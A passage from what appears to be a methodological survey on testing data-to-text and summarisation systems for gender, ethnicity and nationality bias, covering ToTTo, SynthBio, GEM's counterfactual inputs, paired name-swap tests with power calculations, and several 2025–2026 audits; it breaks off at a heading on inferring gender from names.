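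Scoring the outputs with several metrics would be an easy first step. Pronouns barely affected BLEU scores in tests by Sun and colleagues, so a gap on both BLEU and BLEURT would be hard to attribute to BLEURT's response to "she". Mille and colleagues also found that BLEURT results often differed from those of their other metrics when they altered inputs, which is another reason to check. In *FairTranslate* (2025), a test of English-to-French translation, male forms scored highest and inclusive forms lowest for every model on both BLEU and the learned metric COMET. This makes a quirk of one metric an unlikely explanation, but both metrics used the same references, so a problem with the references could affect both.

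GEM's data card also lists PARENT, a metric that compares an output with the table as well as the reference, so a model can get credit for correctly mentioning a fact missing from the reference. The ToTTo leaderboard already reports PARENT for the whole test set, so computing it by group would take little extra work for the team that holds the references.

Comparing models on the same examples can help show whether the model contributes to a gap. If one model has a gap of 0.08 between men and women and another has a gap of 0.02, the difference of 0.06 can't come from the tables or references alone, because they were the same for both models. The difference is still subject to sampling error, and the metric may penalise one model's style, such as more frequent use of pronouns. The second model isn't necessarily fair either, because easier tables for women could be hiding a larger fault behind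 its gap of 0.02.

People could rate each group's outputs against the tables, as in the original ToTTo evaluation, which would avoid the metric and any oddities in the references' wording. Raters may also be biased, so a researcher could replace the person's name with "the player" and hide the pronouns while raters check numbers and dates. Differences in table difficulty would remain, so the groups would still need matching.

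Counting errors by type would give the best clue to the cause of a score gap. Suppose raters check 200 sentences about men and 200 about women, and find wrong numbers in 12 of the sentences about men and 13 of those about women, omitted cells in 20 and 19, and wrong pronouns in 1 and 15. The model reads the tables equally well for both groups but often misgenders women, which would hardly change its BLEU score. If the groups differed in wrong numbers instead, unfamiliar tables would be a more likely cause.

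Another experiment can test whether the training data caused a model's gap. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) describes work by Gaut and colleagues on a model that extracts facts from sentences and recognised marriages more reliably for men than for women. They tried three remedies, and only one reduced the bias without making the model less accurate: removing training examples until men and women were equally represented. The same could be done with ToTTo's training tables, but it would require training a second model.

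### Equal quality and stereotyped content

A score gap is evidence of whether a system writes equally good sentences about different groups. People also call a system fair when it doesn't stereotype or demean anyone, and a system can meet either standard without meeting the other. A system that gets more dates wrong for women than for men writes worse sentences about women, even if none of them are demeaning. Another might describe women and men with equal accuracy but mention marriage only for women, and it will still score well if the references do the same.

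Kraft and Usbeck draw on a distinction that Blodgett and colleagues discuss in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias in language technology. Allocational harms are unfair distributions of resources or opportunities. Representational harms include insults, distorted portrayals and the absence of a group, so false statements about women and stereotypes about them can both be representational harms. Either can lead to an allocational harm, for example if an employer relies on a generated biography, but a ToTTo score doesn't measure these later effects.

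Accurate text can still single people out. Field and colleagues found that articles about transgender women devote 7.3% of their length to a "Personal Life" section, compared with 1.9% for matched men. For non-binary people, the figures were 8.5% and 2.7%. These sections often discuss gender identity, which Field and colleagues see as a possible sign of "othering", or treating a group as a departure from the norm. Checking each sentence against the facts would not reveal this pattern, because it comes from what writers choose to mention.

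Kraft and Usbeck point out that a database of US presidents containing only men is accurate, but a system that infers from it that women can't become president draws a false and harmful conclusion. Faithfulness to the input, which ToTTo's designers cared about most, doesn't protect against bias already in the input.

Researchers have looked for stereotyped or demeaning content using classifiers that label a text as positive, neutral or negative, either in general sentiment or in its regard for a group. Kraft and Usbeck describe a study by Mehrabi and colleagues that applied this method to sentences generated from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Sentences about several Islam-related terms leaned negative, while the results for "Christian" and "Hindu" were more mixed. The study found no significant difference by gender.

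A sentiment classifier applied to ToTTo would rate "She lost all five matches" as negative because of the results in the table, so a group with more defeats would appear to be treated worse. Comparing the output's sentiment with the reference's would correct for this, but it would also miss any slight that the model copied from Wikipedia. People would have to read the sentences alongside the tables to find slights that appear in both the output and the reference.

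ToTTo also leaves little room for stereotypes, since a model has to describe chosen cells in a single sentence. A system that passed a content test on ToTTo might still fail one when writing a whole biography. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) tested language models on writing stories and answering multiple-choice questions, using the same set of stereotypes, and found notably different biases in the two tasks. This is a reason for caution about extrapolating from ToTTo to longer texts.

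## Test sets of invented people with chosen gender and nationality

ToTTo has few people with a recorded ethnicity, and the topics of its tables may differ between men and women. A team that invents the people in its test set can decide how many belong to each group and what else their records contain. *SynthBio* (Yuan et al., 2021) does this for WikiBio, a task in which a system receives the infobox from a real person's Wikipedia page and writes the opening of the biography. WikiBio has 728,321 infoboxes. SynthBio has 2,249 records of invented people and 4,692 biographies, or about two references per record.

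### How the records and biographies were made

Yuan and colleagues chose five occupations that are common in Wikipedia (musical artist, sportsperson, scientist, writer and artist) and three rare ones (spy, theologian and mountaineer). They started with 350 records for each occupation. For each record, a program drew the gender from male, female and non-binary with equal probability, the nationality from five countries picked at random for that occupation, and a birth date between 1850 and 2000.

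A language model with 137 billion parameters generated the rest of each record, starting with a name, then a birthplace and the date and place of death, and then details such as parents, a partner, a spy's codename or a mountaineer's ascents. Human editors spent about two and a half minutes on each record. For example, they deleted a death date in 2054 and moved a relationship from 1839–1855 to 1939–1955 because the person was born in 1913. They changed 44% of the records and discarded about 2%.

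A closely related model then wrote three biographies for each record. The editors removed statements that the record didn't support, added missing facts and corrected pronouns. They discarded 43% of the 8,304 drafts and changed nearly all the others.

The pronouns show how much the editing mattered. Yuan and colleagues classified each biography by its most frequent kind of pronoun:

| Majority pronoun | WikiBio test set | SynthBio drafts | SynthBio after editing |
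|---|---|---|---|
| He | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| She | 12% | 40% | 37% |
| They | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| Undetermined | 27% | 6% | 2% |

About a third of the records were for non-binary people, but only 9% of the drafts mainly used "they". The model therefore used "they" consistently for at most about a quarter of the non-binary people.

Because the program drew gender separately from occupation, female spies should be about as common as male spies. Occupation is therefore unlikely to explain a difference in scores between men and women, as it could in ToTTo. The groups are also much larger. If the pronoun shares apply to records as well as biographies, SynthBio has about 850 men, 830 women and 520 people described with "they". The minimum detectable difference is about 0.14 standard deviations between men and women, and 0.16 between men and the "they" group. It was more than one standard deviation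 for the seven people in ToTTo outside the two gender groups.

### Facts that a model can recall

Invented people also prevent a model from scoring well by recalling facts about someone famous. To show this problem, Yuan and colleagues gave their language model three sample biographies and the name of a real person, but no record. The model described Al Alberts as a musician from Philadelphia who founded the vocal group the Four Aces, and Bill Kazmaier as an American powerlifter and strongman. It correctly described Ken MacLeod as a Scottish science fiction writer, but credited him with a 1999 award for *Newton's Wake*, a novel published in 2004. These three examples were selected, so they don't show how often such recall works.

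In a test on real people, a model's ability to recall facts about them can look like skill at describing data. Many WikiBio references contain facts missing from the infobox. If the reference for Alberts mentioned the Four Aces and the infobox didn't, a model could still match it from memory, which it couldn't do for an obscure singer. Suppose recall adds 0.05 to the model's score on each famous person, and 60% of the men but only 20% of the women in a test set are famous. The average score for men would be 0.02 higher even if the model used the infoboxes equally well for both groups.

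Facts a model memorized in training can still conflict with SynthBio's records. One of its invented writers, Tacettin Güntekin, is credited with *Saatleri Ayarlama Enstitüsü* and *Çalıkuşu*, two real Turkish novels by other authors. To describe the record correctly, a model has to follow it even if it has learned who wrote the novels.

### More faithful biographies and lower scores

Yuan and colleagues trained three sizes of T5 on WikiBio and tested them on both datasets. The table shows the results for the largest model (783 million parameters) when it generated text by searching for the most probable output. Human raters scored faithfulness from 1 to 4, where 4 means nearly everything in the biography is in the record. Coverage is the share of the record's attributes that the biography mentions. ROUGE measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the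 same order, though not necessarily side by side.

| Measure | WikiBio | SynthBio |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the references | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Coverage of the references | 44% | 86% |
| Faithfulness of T5's outputs | 3.16 | 3.7 |
| Coverage of T5's outputs | 35% | 33% |
| PARENT F-score | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| BLEURT | −0.190 | −0.567 |
| ROUGE | 41.9 | 20.4 |

Human raters found T5's biographies of the invented people in SynthBio more faithful than its WikiBio biographies, but the SynthBio biographies scored much lower on all three automatic metrics. Yuan and colleagues conclude that WikiBio's poor references inflate scores on that dataset. They rule out recall as an explanation because the human ratings were higher for SynthBio.

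That argument isn't convincing, because a recalled fact that is missing from the record lowers the faithfulness rating but can raise the ROUGE score if the reference contains it. Recall could therefore produce the pattern in the table. Coverage is another possible explanation. T5 learned from WikiBio to mention about a third of the attributes, while SynthBio's references mention nearly all of them, so T5's outputs leave out much of what the references contain. The comparison shows that SynthBio is a different test from WikiBio, but not how much of the difference comes from the subjects' fame.

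### Results by gender and nationality

Yuan and colleagues compared groups and write that "performance is equal across genders", but they give no scores or margins of error. A large gap would have been easy to find in groups of this size, so the statement is more informative than a similar one about ToTTo would be.

Scores could be equal even if T5 used the wrong pronouns, because a wrong pronoun may hardly affect a score. WikiBio's infoboxes have no gender field, and few of its biographies mainly use "they", so T5 had little chance to learn to use "they" for a person whose record says "non-binary". The paper doesn't report how often T5's pronouns matched the recorded gender.

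Scores varied more by nationality. For the largest T5 model, the PARENT F-score ranged from 0.028 to 0.084, and Yuan and colleagues found no pattern in the variation. These scores probably come from outputs in which T5 chose words partly at random. Those outputs averaged 0.049, which is within this range, while the average in the table above is lower than the score for any nationality.

Chance could explain some of the range. With eight occupations and five countries for each, there are 40 nationalities if no country repeats, with about 56 records per nationality. Even if T5 wrote equally well about all 40, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by almost 0.6 standard deviations. The paper doesn't report the standard deviation, so readers can't compare this with the observed range.

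Occupation could explain more of the score differences between nationalities. Each occupation has its own five countries, so nationality and occupation are linked even though every occupation started with the same number of records. T5 scored significantly higher on sportspeople than on the other occupations. If Georgia came up only for sportspeople and Andorra only for writers, Georgians could score higher than Andorrans for that reason alone. Drawing from the same list of countries for every occupation would have prevented this.

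### Ethnicity, discarded drafts and errors in the references

Yuan and colleagues did not set an ethnicity for the people in SynthBio. A name or birthplace may suggest one, but SynthBio can't replace ToTTo's comparison between African Americans and US citizens.

Discarding drafts could also have left the genders unevenly represented. If the editors had kept equal shares for each gender and corrected every pronoun, about a third of the final biographies would mainly use "they", but only 23% do. The editors may have missed wrong pronouns, discarded more drafts about non-binary people, or both. The dataset is public and each record has a gender field, so anyone could check the balance by counting the remaining records for each gender.

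The discards were spread unevenly over the records. If each draft had the same independent 43% chance of being discarded, about 8% of the records would have lost all three biographies, but about 18% were lost between the edited records and the final dataset. Some records were evidently much harder to turn into acceptable biographies, and leaving them out may make the test set easier. If these records were more common for some nationalities, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

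An audit by Yuan and colleagues found inconsistent pronouns in the surviving biographies, especially those of non-binary people. Susanne Strasser's biography, for example, includes the phrase "they were well-known for her feminist stance". The audit also found too many Western institutions and awards. For example, Beata Gogia, a Georgian athlete, competes for the United States at the Olympics, and Seung Ki Ahn, a Korean, served in the US military. A comparison of Koreans with Americans in SynthBio may therefore include Koreans whose lives are partly American.

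Even the examples printed in the paper contain mistakes. The record for Mari Rami, an Andorran writer, gives her birth year as 1901, but the reference has 1931. Güntekin's record dates an award to 1983, eleven years after his death, but the reference gives 1963. A model that copies either record correctly will not match the reference. These errors lower every model's scores and would create a gap between groups if the editors made more of them for one group.

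*MiTTenS* (2024) reused 640 SynthBio examples to test whether translation systems preserve a person's gender when translating into English. It used invented people partly because language models may have been trained on biographies of real people. But it kept only passages with "he" or "she", which removed the non-binary people who set SynthBio apart. SynthBio has been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its biographies too.

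### Fictional and counterfactual inputs in GEM's 2024 task

WikiBio and SynthBio differ in their references, occupations and record lengths, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of recall. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) collected small sets of Wikidata facts about people and made two altered versions of each, keeping the structure and changing only the names and values. The counterfactual version swaps in other real entities of the same type, and the fictional version uses entities that a language model invented. They found that the quality of ChatGPT's text was significantly related to what the model already knew about the data.

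GEM adopted this method for a shared task, in which several teams submit outputs for the same inputs. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) used the WebNLG test set and 1,800 new sets of Wikidata facts about randomly chosen people. Each had a factual, a counterfactual and a fictional version. A factual input might state that Barack Obama was born in 1961, the counterfactual one that Lady Gaga was born in 1961, and the fictional one that Wonyer Lator was born in 4397.

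Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, published the human ratings. Raters used a scale from 1 to 7 to judge, among other things, whether a text contained only information from the input. These are the averages for the six systems that submitted English outputs for every dataset:

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
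|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

RDFpyrealb, whose ratings barely changed, is the only system that consists entirely of handwritten rules, so it has no remembered facts that could help with Obama or interfere with Lady Gaga. The other five use language models, and their ratings fell on both altered versions. This fits the idea that familiarity helps, although a birth year of 4397 is also strange in a way that SynthBio's edited records are not.

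Human ratings were generally lower for counterfactual inputs, but on the Wikidata inputs, five of the six systems had a higher BLEU score for the counterfactual version than for the factual one. DCU-NLG-PBN's score, for example, rose from 24.0 to 30.3. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the references.

Neither GEM paper controlled or analysed the gender, nationality or ethnicity of the people in the inputs. The organisers chose 180 inputs per dataset for evaluation, balancing only the number of facts, and reported results by dataset, system and language. Replacing Obama with Lady Gaga changes gender, ethnicity and occupation at once, so the ratings can't show which of these affected a system.

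### Later tests with the same design

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) used GEM's inputs to test Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The model added unsupported facts in 2.7% of factual cases, 1.8% of fictional cases and 20.9% of counterfactual cases. By this measure, it had difficulty with inputs that contradicted known facts but not with unfamiliar people.

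However, the judge was also Llama 3.3, and it may have marked some sentences as unsupported because they were false in reality. Lango and Dušek also tested rule-based programs, which can't recall anything about the people they describe. The judge still marked more facts as unsupported in the output of the program written by GPT-4.1 when the inputs were counterfactual (6.9%) than when they were factual (3.4%). Judging errors could therefore account for some of Llama's increase, though probably not most of it.

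GEM doesn't appear to have run a new data-to-text task in 2025. INLG (2025), the conference that hosted the 2024 results, listed only one proposal for a new shared task, on live commentary. The closest successor is a separate study, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, in which Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) applied GEM's three-way design to facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and tested nine open-weight models in four languages.

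Faithfulness was only slightly lower, by 0.030 points for fictional inputs and 0.049 for counterfactual ones on a scale from 1 to 5, when scored by Kimi K3, the language model used as the main judge. With another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the counterfactual drop was 0.177 for the same outputs. Kimi K3 agreed better with human ratings, but its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on factual outputs and only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the counterfactual drop in Kimi K3's scores, so the models may have had no real difficulty with counterfactual inputs.

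Some errors did come from facts the models remembered. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. But the small models were little better than chance at telling whether an input was factual, and the best model was right only 54% of the time. So the small average effect may partly reflect how little the models knew about these subjects. It doesn't show that they would be equally faithful when describing someone famous.

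Kochelka and colleagues didn't compare groups of people either. A researcher could look up the gender of the 180 real people in GEM's factual Wikidata sample, but if the sample had the same share of women as Wikidata did in 2022, only about 43 would be women. The minimum detectable difference between men and women would then be about half a standard deviation, more than three times as large as in SynthBio.

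## Paired tests that change only the gender, name or nationality

In a paired test, a researcher gives a system the same record twice, changing only one thing about the person, such as their gender, name or nationality. The topic, layout and number of highlighted cells stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two outputs. These factors are hard to rule out when the inputs are unaltered. According to *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), it is difficult with real documents to separate bias in the summaries from bias already in the input.

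Paired tests also depend much less on demographic labels. ToTTo's test set has fewer than five examples about Yoruba people, but a researcher can put a Yoruba name into any suitable record.

### One record in two versions

Suppose a test set includes a table about an invented German runner, Anna Keller, and a researcher wants a second version about a man:

| | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | Anna Keller | Jonas Keller |
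| Competition | 2016 German Championships | 2016 German Championships |
| Event | Women's 400 metres | Men's 400 metres |
| Position | 1st | 1st |
| Personal best | 52.8 seconds | 52.8 seconds |
| Reference | Anna Keller won the women's 400 metres at the 2016 German Championships and set her personal best of 52.8 seconds. | Jonas Keller won the men's 400 metres at the 2016 German Championships and set his personal best of 52.8 seconds. |

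Changing only the name would leave a man in a women's race, and any drop in quality might come from that contradiction. The reference also needs a new first name, event title and pronoun. If the researcher left the reference unchanged, a perfect sentence about Jonas would score 67 BLEU instead of 100, which would look like bias against men.

The time is harder to handle, because a woman could win a national title in 52.8 seconds but a man could not. The researcher can keep the time, which makes the record implausible, or enter a faster one, which changes something other than gender. A new time with the same number of digits probably makes the table no harder to describe, so entering a faster time seems the better choice.

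Teams and leagues need similar care. A female basketball player's record might list the WNBA and the Minnesota Lynx, which would have to become the NBA and the Minnesota Timberwolves in the male version. The two records would still differ in how clearly they indicate gender, because only the women's league has a gender marker in its name.

Changing a nationality can affect even more of the record. If Anna Keller becomes Kenyan, the German Championships should probably become the Kenyan ones. Giving her a Kenyan name but leaving her German instead tests how a model responds to the name alone.

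Putting new names into both versions is safer than comparing an original with an edited copy. A model may have seen the original table and its reference in training, and would then do better on it whatever the person's gender. If the researcher only changed women's records into men's, this advantage would look like a bias towards women. Starting with equal numbers of men's and women's records also helps, because any awkwardness from the editing then affects both groups.

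A third version, in which Anna becomes Laura, would show how much the output changes when the name changes but the gender doesn't. Without it, a researcher might attribute to gender a difference that any change of name could cause.

### How much precision pairing adds

Two versions of one table tend to be easy or hard together, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. If scores have a standard deviation of σ in each version and a correlation of ρ between versions, the variance of the difference for one pair is

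σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

For n pairs, the standard error and the minimum detectable difference are therefore

SE = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

MDD ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0, this is the formula for two separate groups of equal size. The table shows how the correlation changes the result:

| Correlation between versions | MDD with 128 pairs (in units of σ) | Pairs needed to find a gap of 0.1σ |
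|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 780 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 310 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 80 |

If the two scores in each pair have a correlation of 0.8, 128 pairs are as informative as two separate groups of 640 each. The correlation depends on the model's settings as well as the tables. If the model chooses words partly at random, its two outputs will differ even for identical inputs, which lowers the correlation. Generating several outputs for each version and averaging their scores reduces this noise.

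When raters mark each output as either accurate or inaccurate, only the pairs with different verdicts are informative about the gap in accuracy. Suppose that in 128 pairs, both sentences are accurate in 99 and both are inaccurate in 20. In eight pairs only the sentence about the man is accurate, and in one only the sentence about the woman is. If gender made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. A researcher who ignored the pairing and compared 107 accurate sentences out of 128 with 100 out of 128 would get a p-value of about 27% and probably dismiss the same gap as chance.

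These calculations treat the names as fixed. A test that uses "Anna" and "Jonas" in all 128 pairs can measure precisely how a model responds to those two names, but it reveals little about women and men in general. If the average scores for names of the same gender vary with a standard deviation of 0.1σ, using k names per gender adds 2 × 0.01σ²/k to the variance of the gap. With one name per gender, the minimum detectable difference between genders rises from 0.16σ to 0.43σ, which cancels the entire gain from pairing. With 20 names per gender, it is 0.18σ.

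### Name and gender changes in NL-Augmenter

The software behind GEM's test sets can change the gender, name or nationality in a text and leave the rest as it was. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 117 programs that alter texts and 23 that select subsets. Researchers contributed the programs in return for co-authorship.

Several of the programs change names or gender. One replaces a person's name in both the input and the reference, as the Keller example requires. Another swaps first names and gendered words such as "shepherd" and "shepherdess". A program for Spanish also adjusts adjectives and articles to match the new gender.

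The largest program for replacing names uses 42,812 names from 141 countries. It picks a country and a gender, then a name that fits both. Dhole and colleagues built it because earlier tools used a narrow range of names. Of the names that also appear in CheckList, an older testing tool, 34% are popular in the United States and only 0.4% in India. Dhole and colleagues don't mention changing pronouns in their description of the program, so anyone using it on ToTTo would need to check that a man's name doesn't end up beside "her".

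GEM's data-to-text tests used none of these programs. Mille and colleagues changed data-to-text inputs in only two ways, by shuffling the order of components such as table rows and by replacing numbers in the English WebNLG data. They mention that the software can also apply a change to a selected subset, but they didn't use this option. With it, a researcher could rename the people in the 128 examples about African Americans.

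Dhole and colleagues didn't fill the gap either, because they tested the programs only on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They labelled 92 programs as suitable for turning one text into another, but only one as suitable for turning tables into text.

### Olympic events as natural pairs

Many sporting events have a men's and a women's competition, so they provide real pairs without implausible times or mismatched teams. *Sports and Women's Sports* (Biester, 2025) used 169 such pairs of team events from the Olympic Games between 1988 and 2021.

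Biester asked six language models who had won the medals. One version of each question specified the gender, as in "the Women's Rowing Coxed Eights event", and the other left it out. Annotators marked the countries in each answer, and Biester scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing countries.

Three measures of bias run from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring men. The knowledge gap is the F1 score for men's events minus the score for women's events when the question specifies the gender. The other two measures apply when the question doesn't specify it. If an answer mentions gender, it scores 1 for listing only men's medallists, −1 for listing only women's and 0 for listing both. If an answer doesn't mention gender, Biester compares it with both sets of results and takes the F1 score for the men's event minus the score for the women's.

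| Model | Average F1 | Knowledge gap | Bias when the answer mentions gender | Bias when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

None of the knowledge gaps was statistically significant. When the question didn't specify a gender, all models described the men's event more often than the women's. This bias was significant for every model except the two Llamas in answers that mentioned gender, and for most models in answers that didn't. Answers that don't mention gender are more likely to mislead, because readers can't tell that they describe only the men's event.

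The direction of the bias depended on the sport. Across all six models, the average bias was 0.43 for fencing and 0.36 for swimming, but −0.32 for artistic gymnastics, where the answers favoured women. Biester links the gymnastics result to the sport's reputation as feminine and to its television coverage.

Biester concludes that the models perform about equally well on men's and women's events, but the test may have been too weak to support this. If F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the test ignored the pairing, the minimum detectable difference with 169 events per gender would be about 0.09, which is larger than any gap in the table. Biester's test randomly reassigned gender labels to the scores 10,000 times. Swapping labels only within pairs would have made the test more sensitive, but Biester doesn't say whether the test did this.

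The pairs are also less closely matched than two versions of one record would be. If the same country wins the women's event at almost every Games while the men's champions vary, a model can guess the women's results more easily. The study covers only two genders, and Biester notes that sport may show more bias than other subjects.

The models had to answer from memory, whereas a data-to-text system receives the facts, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately a system would copy medallists from a table. The bias towards men's events is more relevant. If the word "Women's" appears only in an unhighlighted cell, a model may write "he" or fail to mention that it was the women's event. A researcher could test this by turning the same Olympic results into tables, with and without the gender in the event title.

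### Names that make models invent a nationality

A name can also lead a model to add facts. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this in summarisation, where the input is text. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 nationalities and changed only each person's name, replacing it with one from another country.

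In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described "a former athlete from France", but the summary claimed that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. Ladhak and colleagues counted a summary as wrong if it gave the nationality associated with the new name. They sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and tested two models trained on one-sentence news summaries:

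| Origin of the new name | BART: summaries with the wrong nationality | PEGASUS: summaries with the wrong nationality |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |

PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copies more. It copied runs of 8.5 words on average, compared with two for BART. BART invented a European nationality in 21% of cases when the European name was in an Asian or African person's biography, but in 6% when it was in an American or European person's.

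The new names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, so the models might have memorised them. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. BART's error rate was 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, but only 4% for German names and 2% for French names. They take the persisting difference between regions as evidence against memorisation. But with the Wikipedia names, the averages in their chart are about 11% for Germany and 16% for France, so memorisation may well explain many of the errors with European names. It can't explain the errors with Asian names, which were at least as common with names from outside Wikipedia.

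BART's errors were most common for nationalities it could predict from a name alone. When Ladhak and colleagues prompted it with "[Name] is a citizen of", it was right for 71% of Asian names and 14% of names from the Americas. They suggest one reason is that Korean or Vietnamese names point to a single country, while Swahili names could come from Kenya or Tanzania. Their definition of an error may also widen the difference in error rates, because a summary that called someone with a Cuban name Mexican would not count as an error.

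Training only small added layers instead of the whole model cut BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, but Asian names still had the most errors. *AdvSumm* (2025), which proposes a training method to reduce such bias, also found higher error rates for Asian names with standard BART than with its own method.

These percentages don't carry over to data-to-text generation, but researchers can run the same test on tables. They could put a Japanese name in a French athlete's table and count how often the output calls the person Japanese. This count doesn't use a reference sentence or BLEURT score, so it avoids the biases of both. Models that stay close to the highlighted cells would probably make fewer such errors, as PEGASUS did. But many tables don't state a nationality, so nothing in the input would contradict a guess.

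### Audits from 2026 of stated gender and pronouns

Another way to vary gender is to state it in the prompt. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write short messages for or against clean energy, with prompts that stated the intended reader's gender and age. A first set of 48 messages varied only gender, age group and stance. The main set of 1,320 messages also varied the US region and the theme, such as the economy or patriotism.

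In the main set, all three models used more certain language for men and more hedging, such as "might" or "could", for women. Islam's certainty score runs from −1 (only hedges) to 1 (only certain expressions). GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the other two models had similar gaps. But messages to women contained more commands. Mistral's averaged 2.30 commands for women and 2.10 for men.

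Islam also measured how often messages used verbs that suggest the reader is in control, but this score is less reliable. The published averages are consistent with each other only if about 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained any of the listed verbs. Judging by the paper's examples, the score also appears to count nouns such as "waves" and "trips" as verbs.

Every message for men has a counterpart for women with the same age group, stance, region and theme, giving 220 pairs per model. Islam used a test for independent groups, so a paired analysis might detect smaller differences in the same messages. The study is weaker evidence about data-to-text systems than a test that changes the person described, because there may be reasons to address readers differently that don't apply when reporting how someone placed in a race.

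In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how models refer to the person a text describes. They had 100 people write 640 short English texts, each about someone identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a family relationship such as "husband". The texts refer to this person as "he", "she" or "they", or use no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy, producing 2,560 outputs.

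When the original text had "he" or "she", the models used the wrong gender in less than 5% of cases. When the text had "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, and the gender they chose followed stereotypes. If the noun suggested neither gender, they used "he" more often than "she". In one example, Gemini called a social worker of unstated gender "the nice lady".

ToTTo's tables usually have no pronouns, so they resemble the texts in which the models most often guessed gender. The comparison is limited because Kotek and colleagues count every added "he" or "she" as an error, while in ToTTo "he" is correct for Travis Kelce even if the highlighted cells don't show his gender. Mentions of a partner may be a particular risk in longer biographies. When a text described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently assuming that anyone with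 a husband is a woman. A record that lists a man's husband could produce the same mistake.

ProText doesn't contain true pairs because it uses a separate text for each combination of noun and pronoun. Some of the differences between combinations could come from the texts themselves. Swapping the pronouns within each text would remove this uncertainty. Both 2026 audits used models released by early 2025, so the error rates they report may not apply to current models.

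### What a response to a changed name means

A name can suggest more than gender or ethnicity, including when someone was born, which region they come from and whether their parents were rich or poor. If a researcher replaces a name common among wealthy white Americans with one common among poor Black Americans, the difference in class, ethnicity or both could explain a change in the output. It helps to choose names that suggest a similar age and class, and to use many names per group. Stating the ethnicity in the record avoids relying on the name, but ToTTo's tables rarely have such a field.

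Some changes make a record unbelievable. If the table is about a famous person, a drop in output quality after a name change may come from a conflict with facts the model learned in training, as with the counterfactual inputs in GEM's 2024 task. Obscure or invented people are therefore safer subjects.

Even a well-designed paired test measures only how a model responds to the changed cue, which may be very different from how it performs on real records. For example, if a model writes badly about dance, changing a dancer's name from Anna to Jonas would leave the sentence just as bad. The paired gap would be zero, even if the women in the data received worse sentences on average because more of them are dancers.

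## Filling in missing gender and ethnicity labels

Wikidata leaves most people's ethnicity blank, but a person's Wikipedia article or name may indicate it. Every method of inferring ethnicity from these sources mislabels some people, usually far more often in some groups than in others.

### Pronouns and categories in Wikipedia articles

The simplest way to fill in a missing gender is to count pronouns in the person's article. If "she" and "her" occur 40 times and "he" and "his" three times, the subject is probably a woman. Short articles are harder to label because they may contain no pronouns or mention a spouse as often as the subject. "They" also refers to teams and bands, so non-binary people are hard to identify by counting pronouns.

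Nobody appears to have published an error rate for inferring gender from pronoun counts in ToTTo's articles. Comparing the counts with Wikidata's existing gender labels would make the method look too accurate, because bots took some of those labels from the pronouns in the same articles.

Wikipedia's editors also sort articles into categories, some of which mention ethnicity or descent, but a program can easily misread them. *Science and Ethnicity* (2014) used a program to collect 215,672 names from the categories of 19 nationalities to train a classifier. The program put names from "British people of Indian descent" under English names and collected "Spice Girls" as a name from "British musicians". Reading the categories by hand would avoid such mistakes. But if editors use these categories mainly for minorities, as they seem to do with Wikidata's ethnic group property, the method will identify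 more African Americans but not the white Americans to compare them with.

### Inferring gender and ethnicity from names

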